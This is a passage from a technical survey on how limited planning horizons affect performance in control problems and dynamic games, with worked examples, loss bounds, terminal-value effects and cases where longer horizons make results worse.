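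But in this example the planner with the wrong forecast gets 2, the best possible result, while the agent with the correct forecast gets 1. An agent who had continued often enough to learn that she takes B would presumably also have noticed that she ends up with 2. Jehiel's concept requires her to learn which move comes next without learning what the whole sequence is worth, which might be reasonable when payoffs arrive years later but seems odd in a game this short.

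### Players with different horizons

In a limited forecast equilibrium, one player can look further ahead than the other. Jehiel contrasts this with the usual look-ahead method in chess programs, which assumes that the opponent searches to the same depth and evaluates positions in the same way. This assumption is usually defended as cautious, because if the program evaluates positions well, preparing for an equally good opponent also protects it against worse ones. That defence fails in games where one player's loss is not the other's gain.

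Public debt is one such game, because the government and the central bank both affect it and may plan over different periods. *Moving Horizon Control in Dynamic Games* (van den Broek, 1999) defines two solution concepts based on Nash equilibrium for players with moving horizons, and uses a model of government debt to illustrate the advantages and disadvantages of such planning. *A Nash equilibrium for differential games with moving-horizon strategies* (Di Bartolomeo, Semmler and Saltari, 2022) defines an equilibrium in which each player predicts the effects of everyone's actions over a moving window. The paper computes this equilibrium with nonlinear MPC and applies it to a monetary union in which three players try to stabilise debt. In related work on fiscal and monetary policy, Di Bartolomeo, Di Pietro and Semmler found that policymakers' horizons matter for debt stabilisation.

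Di Bartolomeo and colleagues offer two interpretations of a short horizon, one from work on limited rationality and one from political economy. Anyone measuring rationality has to choose between them, even though the equations may be the same. A minister who will leave office in two years, and does not care what happens afterwards, has a task length of two years and sees all of it. If the minister instead cares about the next 20 years but can forecast only two, the plan is truncated. Jungers, Papavassilopoulos and Abou-Kandil (2012), in *Feedback Nash Strategy for games with player-dependent time horizons*, study players like the departing minister, whose objectives cover different lengths of time.

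When players have different horizons, a player's results may be a poor measure of how far ahead she looks. Suppose that in spring one farm ignores everything after the current season, while the other plans for the whole year and knows how its neighbour behaves. The short-sighted farm removes nothing in spring and the far-sighted one removes 0.18. In autumn each removes 0.27, and 0.27 remains. The short-sighted farm pays 0.149 and the far-sighted one 0.182, so a ranking by cost would put the short-sighted farm first. If both had planned for the whole year, each would have paid 0.130.

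If the far-sighted farm had wrongly assumed that its neighbour also saw the whole year, it would have removed slightly less in spring and its cost would have been 0.183, hardly any worse. In other games, such a mistake could raise a player's cost much more. *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) models players who are unsure how far their opponents can see, so the equilibrium has to describe their beliefs as well as their strategies.

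Competition need not push everyone towards the same horizon either. *Three steps ahead* studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length, where a player's foresight is the number of rounds before the end at which she learns when the game will stop. If players can sometimes but not always tell how much foresight an opponent has, a stable population contains some players who look one step ahead and others who look three.

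A player's horizon can also change during a game. In *Bounded rationality in a dynamic alternate game*, Espinosa-Avila and Hernández-Quiroz (2013) give domino players a limited amount of computing power instead of a fixed number of steps. In their example, each player has three tiles, and at the start the first player can search only one move ahead. She falls back on the rule of thumb of playing her heaviest tile and misses a line of play that could have won her three points. Later there are fewer possible continuations, so the same computing power lets a player search further ahead, eventually to the end of the game.

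### What happens at the end of the window

The domino player's rule of thumb is a rough terminal value. The pond example shows how much a terminal value can matter. Suppose both farms plan one season at a time, and in spring each puts some value on the amount $r$ it expects to leave in the pond. The table shows what each farm does under three such values.

| Cost assigned to leaving $r$ after spring | Removed in spring | Removed in autumn | Total cost per farm |
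|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| $r^2$, as if the year ended there | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.136 |
| $2r^2/9$, the true cost of $r$ in autumn | 0.154 | 0.231 | 0.130 |

The true cost is $2r^2/9$ because in autumn each farm will remove a third of $r$ and a third will remain, and each of these thirds costs the farm $(r/3)^2$. With that terminal value, farms that look one season ahead behave the same as farms in the feedback equilibrium of the whole year. With a terminal value of zero, their costs are 70% higher. The prediction horizon is one season in every row.

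The control horizon can matter just as much. Grüne and colleagues' planner avoids the final sell-off only because it drops each plan after the first step. If it carried out every plan in full, it would sell everything repeatedly.

### Which solution counts as fully rational

Measuring how far an agent falls short of full rationality requires deciding what a fully rational agent would do, and a game may have several candidates. Jaakkola and Wagener (2020), in *All symmetric equilibria in differential games with public goods*, work out every symmetric equilibrium in a game of investment in a public good, with climate change as the example. Only one of them has continuous strategies, meaning that a small change in the state never makes a player's action jump. Every other equilibrium they find Pareto-dominates it, which means that some players do better and none do worse. A researcher who used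 the continuous equilibrium as the standard of full rationality, because its strategies are well behaved, would be measuring agents against the worst equilibrium in the set.

Players can often do better still by cooperating. *Modeling Rationality to Control Self-Organization of Crowds* (Cristiani, Priuli and Tosin, 2014) ranks pedestrians from "irrational" through "basic" and "rational" to "highly rational". Highly rational pedestrians foresee everyone's movements without error and may reach a Nash equilibrium. Above them the paper places the "optimal" crowd, in which some people accept a worse route for the good of the group. This level applies only to crowds, not to individuals.

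If the two farms agreed to minimise their total cost, each would remove 0.222 in both seasons and pay 0.111. The farms in the middle row of the table pay 0.136. For the same behaviour, this is 4% more than in the feedback equilibrium, 13% more than in the open-loop equilibrium and 22% more than under cooperation.

The choice is easier in two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria give the same value. *Markov Games* (2001) derives bounds on how far the result of receding-horizon play can be from that value. It still analyzes two opponents separately, one who also plans with a receding horizon and one who plays the policy that is worst for the short-sighted player.

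Multiple equilibria can also cause problems within the window. In the room with two exits, the calculation often failed to converge, even with a method designed to stabilise it. Cristiani and colleagues take this as a sign that there are several equilibria, though an algorithm can fail to converge for other reasons. A crowd with full foresight would settle on one equilibrium at the start, but a crowd with limited foresight might face a new choice at every step. The possible outcomes would then branch, and two crowds with the same θ could end up in different places.

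One way to narrow the choice is to use a reference solution that does not depend on the exact length of the horizon. Jehiel calls a solution *hyperstable* if it remains a limited forecast equilibrium for all sufficiently long horizons, and shows that such solutions exist.

A prediction horizon is comparable between studies only if each study also states:

- how far ahead each player looks, in steps and in units of time, and whether the current step counts;
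- what each player believes about the others' horizons and actions, during the window and after it, and how noisy their choices are;
- the control horizon;
- the terminal value, including when it is zero;
- the reference equilibrium, and how the study chose it if there were several.

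## Converting horizon length into lost performance

A planner's *performance loss* is how much worse it does over the whole task because it looks, say, only ten steps ahead. The loss is measured against a reference planner, normally one that looks ahead to the end of the task.

### An investment that pays off late

Suppose a task has 100 steps. At the first step, the planner can pay 5 for an asset that returns 1 at each of the 99 later steps. Buying it earns a net 94 over the whole task, compared with 0 for declining.

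A planner with a prediction horizon of $N$ steps sees the price and the first $N-1$ returns. Without a terminal value, it buys only if $N-1$ is greater than 5. At $N=6$ the returns it sees equal the price, and it breaks the tie by not buying. Extending the horizon from 6 to 7 therefore raises its earnings from 0 to 94, but raises Trimborn's θ only from 0.049 to 0.058. Extending the horizon from 7 to 100 raises θ to 0.628 but does not increase earnings.

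The jump comes at a longer horizon if the asset costs more. At a price of 50, the planner would need a horizon of 52 and would earn 49. A planner with a horizon of 30 loses nothing at a price of 5 but loses 49 at a price of 50, although θ is the same in both cases.

### Steering an unstable system

In a control problem the loss can shrink more gradually. Let the state $x$ be a single number, such as how far a machine is off balance. Left alone, it doubles at every step. The planner can push it by an amount $u$, so that

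$$x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k,$$

and each step costs $x^2 + u^2$. The state starts at 1, the task goes on for ever, and the planner puts no value on the state at the end of its window.

Write $P_j x^2$ for the lowest possible cost of $j$ steps that start from state $x$, with $P_0 = 0$. When $j+1$ steps remain, the best action minimises

$$x^2 + u^2 + P_j(2x+u)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives

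$$u = -\frac{2P_j}{1+P_j}\,x, \qquad \text{next state} = \frac{2x}{1+P_j}, \qquad P_{j+1} = 1 + \frac{4P_j}{1+P_j}.$$

Starting from $P_1$, the values are 1, 3, 4, 4.2, 4.231 and so on, approaching $2+\sqrt5$ (about 4.236), which is the lowest possible cost of the endless task.

With a control horizon of one step, an $N$-step planner acts with $N-1$ further steps left in its window, so it always uses $P_{N-1}$. The table gives its cost over the first 100 steps and θ for a task of that length.

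| $N$ | Action | Next state | Cost over 100 steps | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $2x$ | about $5\times10^{59}$ | 0 |
| 2 | $-x$ | $x$ | 200 | 0.010 |
| 3 | $-1.5x$ | $0.5x$ | 4.333 | 0.020 |
| 4 | $-1.6x$ | $0.4x$ | 4.238 | 0.030 |
| 100 | $-1.618x$ | $0.382x$ | 4.236 | 0.628 |

The one-step planner never acts, because pushing adds to the cost now and the benefit falls outside its window. The two-step planner pushes just hard enough to hold the state at 1, incurring a cost of 2 per step forever. The three-step planner halves the state at each step, and its total cost is 2.3% above the optimum. A fourth step reduces that excess to 0.05%.

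Each of these steps adds about 0.01 to θ. If the task had 10,000 steps instead of 100, θ for the four-step planner would fall to 0.0003, but its loss would stay the same.

### Guarantees for a single planner

These examples are small enough to solve exactly. When nobody can compute the optimum, control theorists look for an upper bound on the loss. *Analysis and design of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes* (Grüne, 2007) does this with a number α that measures how well the short-horizon planner approximates the infinite-horizon problem.

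Let $V_N(x)$ be the lowest cost of the next $N$ steps from state $x$, and $V_\infty(x)$ the lowest cost of the endless task. Suppose the planner pays $\ell$ now and moves to state $x^+$. With unlimited foresight, its remaining cost would fall by exactly $\ell$. A short-horizon planner's estimate usually falls by less, because a new step has come into view. The method looks for an α between 0 and 1 such that, in every state,

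$$V_N(x^+) \le V_N(x) - \alpha\,\ell.$$

Now add up these inequalities over the whole task. Each estimate appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so nearly everything cancels, and α times the total cost is at most $V_N(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the starting state. Since no step has a negative cost, $N$ steps cannot cost more than the endless task, so

$$\text{total cost} \le \frac{V_N(x_0)}{\alpha} \le \frac{V_\infty(x_0)}{\alpha}.$$

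If α is 0.8, for example, the planner's cost is at most 25% above the optimum. Grüne (2009) points out in *Suboptimality estimates for NMPC schemes* that the last inequality can fail if the planner must finish every window in a prescribed set of states, because this requirement can give even a short plan a high cost.

We can calculate α directly in the control example. The three-step planner starts with an estimate of 4, incurs a cost of 3.25 and moves to state 0.5, where its estimate is 1. The estimate has fallen by 3, so α is 3/3.25, or about 0.92. Dividing the initial estimate of 4 by α gives 4.333, which is exactly the planner's total cost. The two-step planner's estimate never falls from 3, so its α is 0 and it has no guarantee.

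This calculation requires $V_N$ in every state, which is rarely available for a large system. Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizon*, need only a list of numbers $\gamma_i$ such that $V_i(x) \le \gamma_i V_1(x)$ in every state. In other words, the best $i$-step plan costs at most $\gamma_i$ times the cheapest single step. For a planner that carries out one step of each plan, their formula reduces to

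$$\alpha_N = 1 - \frac{(\gamma_N-1)\prod_{i=2}^{N}(\gamma_i-1)}{\prod_{i=2}^{N}\gamma_i - \prod_{i=2}^{N}(\gamma_i-1)}.$$

If $\alpha_N$ is positive, the planner's cost is at most $V_\infty/\alpha_N$. This result assumes that the system has a resting point where it can stay at no cost, that every other state has a positive cost, and that the planner uses no terminal value. If the $\gamma_i$ are bounded, $\alpha_N$ approaches 1 as the horizon grows.

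In the control example, $\gamma_i$ is $P_i$. The formula gives an $\alpha_N$ of −3 for a horizon of 2 and −2 for a horizon of 3. It first becomes positive at a horizon of 6, where it is 0.08, and rises to 0.52 at 8 and 0.74 at 10. The six-step planner's cost is therefore guaranteed to be no more than about 13 times the optimum, but its actual cost exceeds the optimum by less than a millionth. Guaranteeing a cost within 1% of the optimum requires a horizon of 22, although the four-step planner's actual cost is already closer than that.

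The formula is pessimistic because it has to cover every system with the same $\gamma_i$. Grüne, Pannek and colleagues note in *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon* (2010), an earlier paper with the same title, that this is unavoidable for planners that carry out one step of each plan before replanning. Whenever α is negative, some system that meets the same assumption fails to settle down under such a planner.

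A tighter guarantee needs more information about the system. Cai, Li and colleagues, in *On Infinite Time Performance of Nonlinear Model Predictive Controllers*, also use the rate at which the remaining cost shrinks along an optimal plan. In the control example, each step of an optimal plan leaves at most a third of the plan's cost still to pay. Their bounds then put the three-step planner's total cost between 4 and 6, and the four-step planner's between 4.2 and 4.725. (The paper assumes a positive terminal cost, but the argument works without one here.)

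Carrying out more of each plan can also improve the guarantee. If all the $\gamma_i$ equal 10, the 2012 formula requires a horizon of 23 for any guarantee when the planner carries out one step at a time, but only 14 when it carries out half of each plan. In the control example with a horizon of 6, carrying out three steps instead of one raises α from 0.08 to 0.36. The actual cost still rises slightly, from 4.236069 to 4.236111, so a better guarantee need not mean better performance.

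Engineers have run into the same difficulty. *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost* (2021) calls horizon bounds for planners without terminal values or constraints "often too conservative for practical applications".

### Discounted tasks and zero-sum games

If later payoffs count for less, a planner can lose only so much by ignoring them. In their paper on economic decisions, Grüne and colleagues show that the loss is at most

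$$\frac{2M\beta^N}{1-\beta},$$

where β is the discount factor and $M$ is an upper limit on the size of the optimal value in any state, for both the short and the endless problem.

If the investment pays out forever, with a price of 5 and β = 0.95, buying is now worth 14, and a planner still needs a horizon of 7 to see that it pays. Owning the asset is worth at most 20, so $M$ is 20 and the bound is $800 \times 0.95^N$. The bound does not fall below 1 until the horizon reaches 131, although the actual loss is zero from a horizon of 7 onward.

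The paper gives a similar example from a standard model of economic growth with β = 0.95. A ten-step planner comes within about $10^{-8}$ of the optimum, although $0.95^{10}$ is still about 0.6, so discounting cannot explain the accuracy. The paper attributes it to the *turnpike property*, which means that optimal plans of different lengths spend most of their time near the same steady state, much as drivers on long trips join the same motorway. A planner whose horizon is long enough to reach that state will start in nearly the right direction, even if it does not look ahead to the end of the problem.

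Discounting also gives a bound for two-player zero-sum games. In *Markov Games*, Hyeong Soo Chang and Steven Marcus study games with finitely many states and actions, in which the state may change at random and one player pays the other. Suppose that no step costs more than $C$ in either direction, and that both players look $H$ steps ahead. The result then differs from the equilibrium value by at most

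$$\frac{2C\,\beta^H(2-\beta)}{(1-\beta)^2}.$$

With $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the total lies between −10 and 10, so two totals cannot differ by more than 20. At a horizon of 10 the bound is 77 and therefore useless. It drops below 20 at a horizon of 23 and below 0.1 at 74.

A second bound applies when only the cost-minimizing player has a short horizon and the other player follows its equilibrium policy. The extra cost is then at most $2C\beta^H/(1-\beta)$, which falls below 0.1 at a horizon of 51. The proof doesn't rely on any special property of the equilibrium policy, so the same bound holds against any opponent, even one who knows exactly which mistakes the short-sighted player will make. The proof does require a suitable terminal value, and $C/(1-\beta)$ in every state is enough. Because this constant adds the same number to every plan, it changes no decision, so the bound also holds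 for a player with a terminal value of zero.

Without discounting, Chang and Marcus bound the average loss per step by $2C\eta^{(H-1)/(s-1)}$. Here $s$ is the number of states, and η, between 0 and 1, is larger when the starting state's influence lasts longer. With 101 states and η = 0.5, halving the bound takes 100 more steps of look-ahead. The result requires that the players can get from any state to any other, whatever fixed policies they follow. The investment would not meet this condition, since nobody can undo the purchase.

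### Games with more than one winner

A bound is harder to get outside zero-sum games. *On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves one for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, in which every player knows the game and observes the state.

Each player $i$ has its own horizon $T^i$. At every step it computes the feedback Nash equilibrium of a game that lasts $T^i$ steps, with zero terminal cost, and carries out its own first action. It thus plans as if everyone shared its horizon. The theorem compares the cost $\tilde J^i$ that the player actually pays with its cost $J^i$ in an equilibrium of the endless game:

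$$|\tilde J^i - J^i| \le \frac{M}{2}\,|x|^2\,\rho^{T_h}.$$

Here $x$ is the starting state and $T_h$ is the shortest horizon of any player. The players can compute $M$ and ρ < 1 from the game's parameters before play begins. If one player looks only five steps ahead, another gets no better guarantee by looking 200 steps ahead than by looking five.

For one range of games in the paper, $M$ is below 0.8 and ρ is at most 0.64. If $|x| = 1$ and the players will accept a gap of 0.01, they need $0.4 \times 0.64^{T_h} \le 0.01$. A horizon of 8 gives 0.0113, which is slightly too large, and a horizon of 9 gives 0.0072, which is small enough.

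These numbers hold only under strict conditions. The state must shrink when nobody acts, and the players' actions must have only a weak effect on the state and on the outputs that enter their costs, relative to the cost of acting. The control example fails these conditions because its state doubles, and the shared pond fails them because pollution stays until somebody removes it. The required horizon also grows if the state shrinks slowly. At a shrinkage of 5% per step, ρ is 0.955, and with the same $M$ the players would need to look 81 steps ahead.

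Even when the conditions hold, a longer horizon may improve performance very little, as in a two-player game whose state shrinks by 40% per step if neither player acts. (In the paper's notation, $A = 0.6$, $C = 0.5$, each $B = 0.03$, each $D = 0.04$ and each $Q = 1$. Each player's own action has weight 0.25 and the other's 0.04, without discounting.) Each player's objective, which it tries to minimize, is 0.189 in the limiting equilibrium, 0.190 if both look one step ahead, and 0.195 if both do nothing. Players with no foresight would therefore meet a tolerance of 0.01, but the theorem still requires nine steps for it.

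Huang and colleagues prove that, under weaker conditions, costs approach the equilibrium costs as every player's horizon grows, but they don't give a usable number of steps. They also report a four-player simulation that doesn't meet the strict conditions, in which a longer horizon can raise a player's cost.

The theorem concerns only the equilibrium that planners with zero terminal cost approach. One game in the paper satisfies the strict conditions and has infinitely many equilibria, so a player could be very close to that equilibrium and still incur a much higher cost than in another. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025) shows that planners can reach any stationary equilibrium of such an infinite-horizon game with the right terminal costs. In its simulations, lengthening the horizon sometimes led to a fixed strategy, sometimes to a repeating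 cycle of strategies, and sometimes to neither. In the last two cases, the players' first move never settles, however long the horizon.

### Terminal values in place of look-ahead

The right terminal value can make up for a short window, as in the example of the farms with the shared pond. According to Grüne, a planner that adds the true value $V_\infty$ of the state it will reach to the cost of getting there makes the optimal choice, even if it plans only one step.

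In the control example, a one-step planner with terminal value $Px^2$ minimises $x^2+u^2+P(2x+u)^2$, the same expression as before. With $P = 3$ it acts exactly like the three-step planner in the table, and with $P = 4$ like the four-step planner. With $P = 2+\sqrt5$ it acts optimally over an infinite horizon. A planner that searches only a few steps ahead can therefore still take distant consequences into account. Somebody may have worked them out beforehand and stored them in the terminal value, or the planner may have learned them from experience.

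The terminal value need not be exact, but errors in one direction can matter much more than errors in the other.

| Terminal value of the one-step planner | Total cost | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5x^2$ | grows without limit | unlimited |
| $2x^2$ | 5.000 | 18% |
| $4.236x^2$ | 4.236 | 0 |
| $10x^2$ | 4.453 | 5% |
| $100x^2$ | 4.923 | 16% |

Estimating a value at more than 20 times its correct size reduces performance less here than estimating it at about half. In the investment example, owning the asset is worth 99 after the first step, but a one-step planner will buy it if it estimates that value at more than 5.

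Chang and Marcus also bound the loss from inaccurate terminal values. If both players plan one step ahead using the same terminal values, accurate to within ε, the result is within $2\beta\varepsilon/(1-\beta)$ of the equilibrium value. With β = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.18. Players with no terminal values would have to look 68 steps ahead to get the same guarantee from the earlier bound.

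A planner without a good terminal value can build a rough one from the last steps of its window. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) multiply the costs of those steps by a weight λ of at least 1. If λ is large enough, the weighted steps act as a terminal cost, and the total cost is at most λ times the optimum from any starting state that their method certifies. In the control example, multiplying the costs of the last three steps of a four-step window by 13/12 lowers the total cost from 4.2381 to 4.2364. This closes most of the small gap that remained, without lengthening the window.

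In games, the choice of terminal cost also affects which kind of equilibrium the players reach. *Fast Newton methods for linear-quadratic dynamic games* (2026) uses terminal costs that extend the solution of a finite-horizon game to an open-loop Nash equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game. Varga, Handwerker and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control*, instead choose horizons and terminal costs that bring repeated open-loop planning closer to the feedback equilibrium. They bound how far the state strays from its equilibrium path, but a user would still have to work out how much performance each player loses as a result.

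### Reporting the loss

The simplest remedy is to report the loss beside the horizon. For the three-step planner in the control example, that would read: "horizon 3, one step carried out, terminal value zero; cost 4.333, compared with 4.236 for a planner whose horizon covers the whole task". It also helps to give the loss for horizons one step shorter and one step longer. An investor with a horizon of 7 loses nothing, for example, but would lose 94 with a horizon of 6.

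Both costs should appear in the task's own units, because a single percentage can mislead. For example, if the loss were expressed as a share of the gap between the one-step planner's cost and the reference cost, the two-step planner would have a loss of practically 0% over 100 steps of the control task, even though its cost is 47 times the optimum. This is because the one-step planner's cost is so large.

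Even if the optimum is unknown, the planner's own calculations can give an upper bound on the loss. When costs are never negative and the terminal value is zero, the best plan for any window costs no more than the best plan for the whole task. The loss is therefore at most the actual cost minus the cost of the best plan for the longest window that can be solved. The three-step planner's own window gives a bound of 4.333 − 4 = 0.333. Solving a six-step window once, from the starting state, lowers the bound to 0.098, and the true loss is 0.097. This takes far less computation than running a six-step planner through the whole task, and the bound is much closer to the true loss than the general guarantees are.

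With several players, the difference in cost can be positive or negative, because players who all fail to reach an equilibrium may have lower costs than they would at that equilibrium.

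## When a longer horizon makes results worse

A measure of rationality should rise as decisions get better. Horizon length can fail this test even when a planner works alone and knows all the facts. Suppose a shopkeeper can earn 1 this month by selling a machine, or sign a contract that pays nothing this month, pays 3 next month and costs 10 the month after. If she considers only this month, she sells, which is the better choice. If she considers two months, she signs and ends up with −7. If she considers all three, she sells.

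A planner who acts alone and has a good model of the world stops making mistakes caused by a short horizon once her horizon covers the whole task. But when there are other players, or the model is poor, a planner can do worse with a very long horizon than with a short one.

### One far-sighted player among short-sighted ones

In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, four players control a shared system with three state variables and two outputs. Each player tries to minimize a combination of its own effort, the other players' effort, and any gap between the outputs and its own targets. The targets conflict. For example, player 1's target is 1 for both outputs, player 2's is −1 for both, and player 4's is 1 for one output and −1 for the other.

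Each player again plans as if everyone else shared its horizon. Players 1 to 3 look either 5 or 200 steps ahead, in four combinations, while player 4's horizon takes every value from 2 to 400. When the first three all look 200 steps ahead, player 4's cost with a long horizon is close to its limiting-equilibrium cost of 1,016.023. The results change when some of them look only five steps ahead.

| Horizons of players 1, 2 and 3 | Player 4's lowest cost | Player 4's cost at horizon 400 |
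|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 200 | 606.039 (at horizon 10) | 835.193 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 198.170 (at horizon 6) | 1,751.839 |

In the bottom row, the other three players also pay more when player 4 looks 400 steps ahead than when it looks six. With horizons of 5, 5, 5 and 6, all four pay less than they would at the limiting equilibrium. Huang and colleagues ran each game for 5,000 steps. If that is the task length, Trimborn's θ for player 4 is 0.001 at horizon 6 and 0.077 at horizon 400, where its cost is almost nine times as high. (This game lies outside the conditions of their theorem on the cost gap, which in any case compares costs as everybody's horizon grows.)

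A smaller game shows how this can happen. Two people share an office whose temperature stays constant unless they change it. One has a heater and wants the room 1 degree warmer than it is now, and the other has an air conditioner and wants it 1 degree cooler. Shifting the temperature by $u$ degrees adds $u^2$ to the penalty of the person who does it, and the shift takes effect one step later. At every step, each person's penalty also increases by the square of the gap between the temperature and their target.

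If both look one step ahead, neither does anything, because the benefit falls outside the window, and each has a loss of 1 per step. With two-step windows, she expects her colleague to cool by $v$, so she minimises $u^2 + (u - v - 1)^2$ and heats by $(1+v)/2$. Her colleague reasons the same way, so she heats by 1, her colleague cools by 1, and the temperature stays where it was. Each now has a loss of 2 per step. As their horizons grow, each works harder in the feedback equilibrium to cancel out the other. In the limit, she heats and her colleague cools by 2.81 per step, and each has a loss of 8.9 per step.

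Now suppose that she looks very far ahead while her colleague looks only one step ahead. She heats by 2.81, expecting her colleague to cancel it with the air conditioner, but her colleague leaves the air conditioner off. At the next step the room is 2.8 degrees warmer. She replans, but again assumes that her colleague is about to start cooling, so she heats by another 1.8. She stops only when the room is 7.9 degrees warmer than at the start, although she wanted it only 1 degree warmer. The table gives the long-run cost per step, with hers first.

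| | Colleague looks one step ahead | Colleague looks very far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| She looks one step ahead | 1 and 1 | 79.5 and 47.8 |
| She looks very far ahead | 47.8 and 79.5 | 8.9 and 8.9 |

Her mistake is to compute an equilibrium that her colleague isn't playing. She measures the temperature at every step, but this doesn't correct the mistake because she never revises her assumption about him. Player 4 makes the same assumption about its opponents, and since those players also have conflicting targets, something similar probably happens in that game. The mistake need not always be this harmful. Against opponents with horizons of 5, 5 and 200, player 4 still does better at horizon 400 than it would at the limiting equilibrium.

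In the office, her best horizon also depends on her colleague's. If he looks one step ahead, she should too, but if he looks far ahead, a one-step horizon is much worse than a longer one.

### Limited foresight and cooperation

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Jehiel found that in the repeated version, limited foresight can produce permanent cooperation and rules out permanent defection. The argument in *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* depends on the assumptions that players' forecasts are correct within their horizon and that their moods about what comes after it are random.

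In a small example, two players each get 5 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Both foresee the current round and the next. A player's mood can also change the relative value of cooperating and defecting by up to 2.5 points in either direction.

A forecast is correct in every mood only if the action it predicts leads by more than 2.5 points within the window. A forecast of permanent defection cannot meet this condition. Defecting now and next round gives a player 2 points, while cooperating now gives her 0 this round and at least 0 in the next. Defection therefore leads by at most 2 points, so in some moods she would cooperate.

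Cooperation can meet this condition. Suppose both players cooperate after any round in which they acted alike and defect after any round in which they acted differently. After a round of cooperation, cooperating again gives 5 + 5 = 10, while defecting gives 6 + 1 = 7. After a round in which they differed, defecting gives 1 + 5 = 6, while cooperating gives 0 + 1 = 1. The predicted action is ahead by 3 in the first case and 5 in the second, so no mood changes the choice.

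Two players with unlimited foresight and no such moods could also cooperate for ever if they cared enough about the future, but they could equally defect for ever, since permanent defection is a best reply to itself. In *Limited Foresight*, a thesis that Jehiel co-supervised, Lilico (2003) reports that cooperation is sometimes the only equilibrium under Jehiel's approach, and that players sometimes do better with shorter foresight.

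Cooperation here depends largely on the players' vagueness about later rounds. If moods could change the comparison by only half a point, two players with the same two-round window could defect for ever, because defection would be ahead by 1 in every round. Jehiel (1998), in *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting*, also models this vagueness as randomness and suggests it may make cooperation easier to sustain. A researcher who shortens the window of an ordinary MPC planner, which has no such randomness, should not expect cooperation to follow.

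### Planning with too little data

A planner's model of the world can also be wrong. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that use data to estimate the effects of their actions, then plan as if those estimates were exact.

Take a courier who can earn 1 today from local deliveries or wait at the port. Waiting earns nothing today but has a 10% chance of bringing a job worth 5 tomorrow, so it is worth 0.5. She does not know the 10% figure and has tried the port twice. There is a 19% chance that the job turned up at least once, in which case she estimates its probability at 50% or more, values waiting at 2.5 or more, and goes to the port. If she considered only today's earnings, she would never make this mistake. After 50 trials, her chance of making it is only about 1%, even if she considers both days. (If the job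 really came half the time, of course, considering only today would be the mistake.)

A longer horizon lets more of these shaky estimates affect the choice. Jiang and colleagues make this precise by counting the *policies*, or rules that give an action for every state, that could be optimal when the rewards are known but the effects of actions are not. An agent that considers only the immediate reward has one such candidate, barring ties. The number never falls as the horizon grows, and for long horizons it reaches at least $A^{S-2}$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $S$ the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, a bad one is more likely to look best by luck. In machine learning this is called *overfitting*, and the usual remedy is to choose from a smaller set.

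Jiang and colleagues mostly vary the horizon through a discount factor γ, counting $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the number of steps, so their horizon is not a sharp cut-off. Let $h$ be the horizon used for planning and $H$ the one used to judge the results. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and the agent has seen every action $n$ times in every state, their bound on the loss becomes

$$\text{loss} \le R\,(H - h + c\,h^2), \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2SA\,|\Pi|}{\delta}}.$$

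The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The term $H-h$ bounds the loss from ignoring later rewards, and $c\,h^2$ bounds the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. If we count every policy as a candidate, $c$ no longer depends on $h$, and the bound is lowest at $h = 1/(2c)$. Four times as much data then doubles the best horizon. However, the bound is far too loose to use as a guarantee. With ten states, two actions, $H = 100$, $R = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 samples of each action in each state, the bound is lowest at a horizon of about ten steps, where it still allows a loss of 95 out of a possible 100.

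In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size, again with $H = 100$, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. As γ increased, the loss fell and then rose. The best γ increased with the amount of data, but even with 50 runs it averaged less than 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of less than three steps.

Too little computation has a similar effect. In a benchmark called RockSample, the agent had an exact model but far too many states to solve the problem completely, so it estimated the value of each action by simulating possible futures up to a fixed depth, which served as the horizon. Jiang and colleagues tested 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations per decision. In each case the agent earned the most reward at an intermediate depth, and this best depth grew with the number of simulations.

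The best horizon is also longer when an agent knows its environment better. *POMRL* (2022) finds this for agents that start with accurate prior information about how their environment works. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the agent's horizon in each state according to how large its model's errors are nearby. This made learning considerably more efficient than with the methods it was compared against.

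### How people plan when the future is random

Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, asked whether people plan less when events are random. Participants moved down a branching tree of treasure chests, going left or right at each step and collecting points. Each chest showed a number from 1 to 9. There were three experiments, each with 100 people and its own source of randomness:

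- some chests ignored their label and paid a random amount;
- chests further down could change value after every move;
- the game sometimes reversed the player's choice of left or right.

Each participant played 150 games at five levels of randomness and always knew the current level. Lei and colleagues used the time before the first choice as a sign of planning effort. In the fitted trend, that time fell by about 47% from no randomness to the highest level in the first experiment, and by a little under 40% in each of the other two.

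People seem to have looked equally far ahead at every level of randomness, but to have become less sensitive to differences in value as randomness increased, as players do in a quantal response equilibrium when the temperature rises. The models that best predicted their choices had both features. Models in which people changed their planning depth instead fitted less well.

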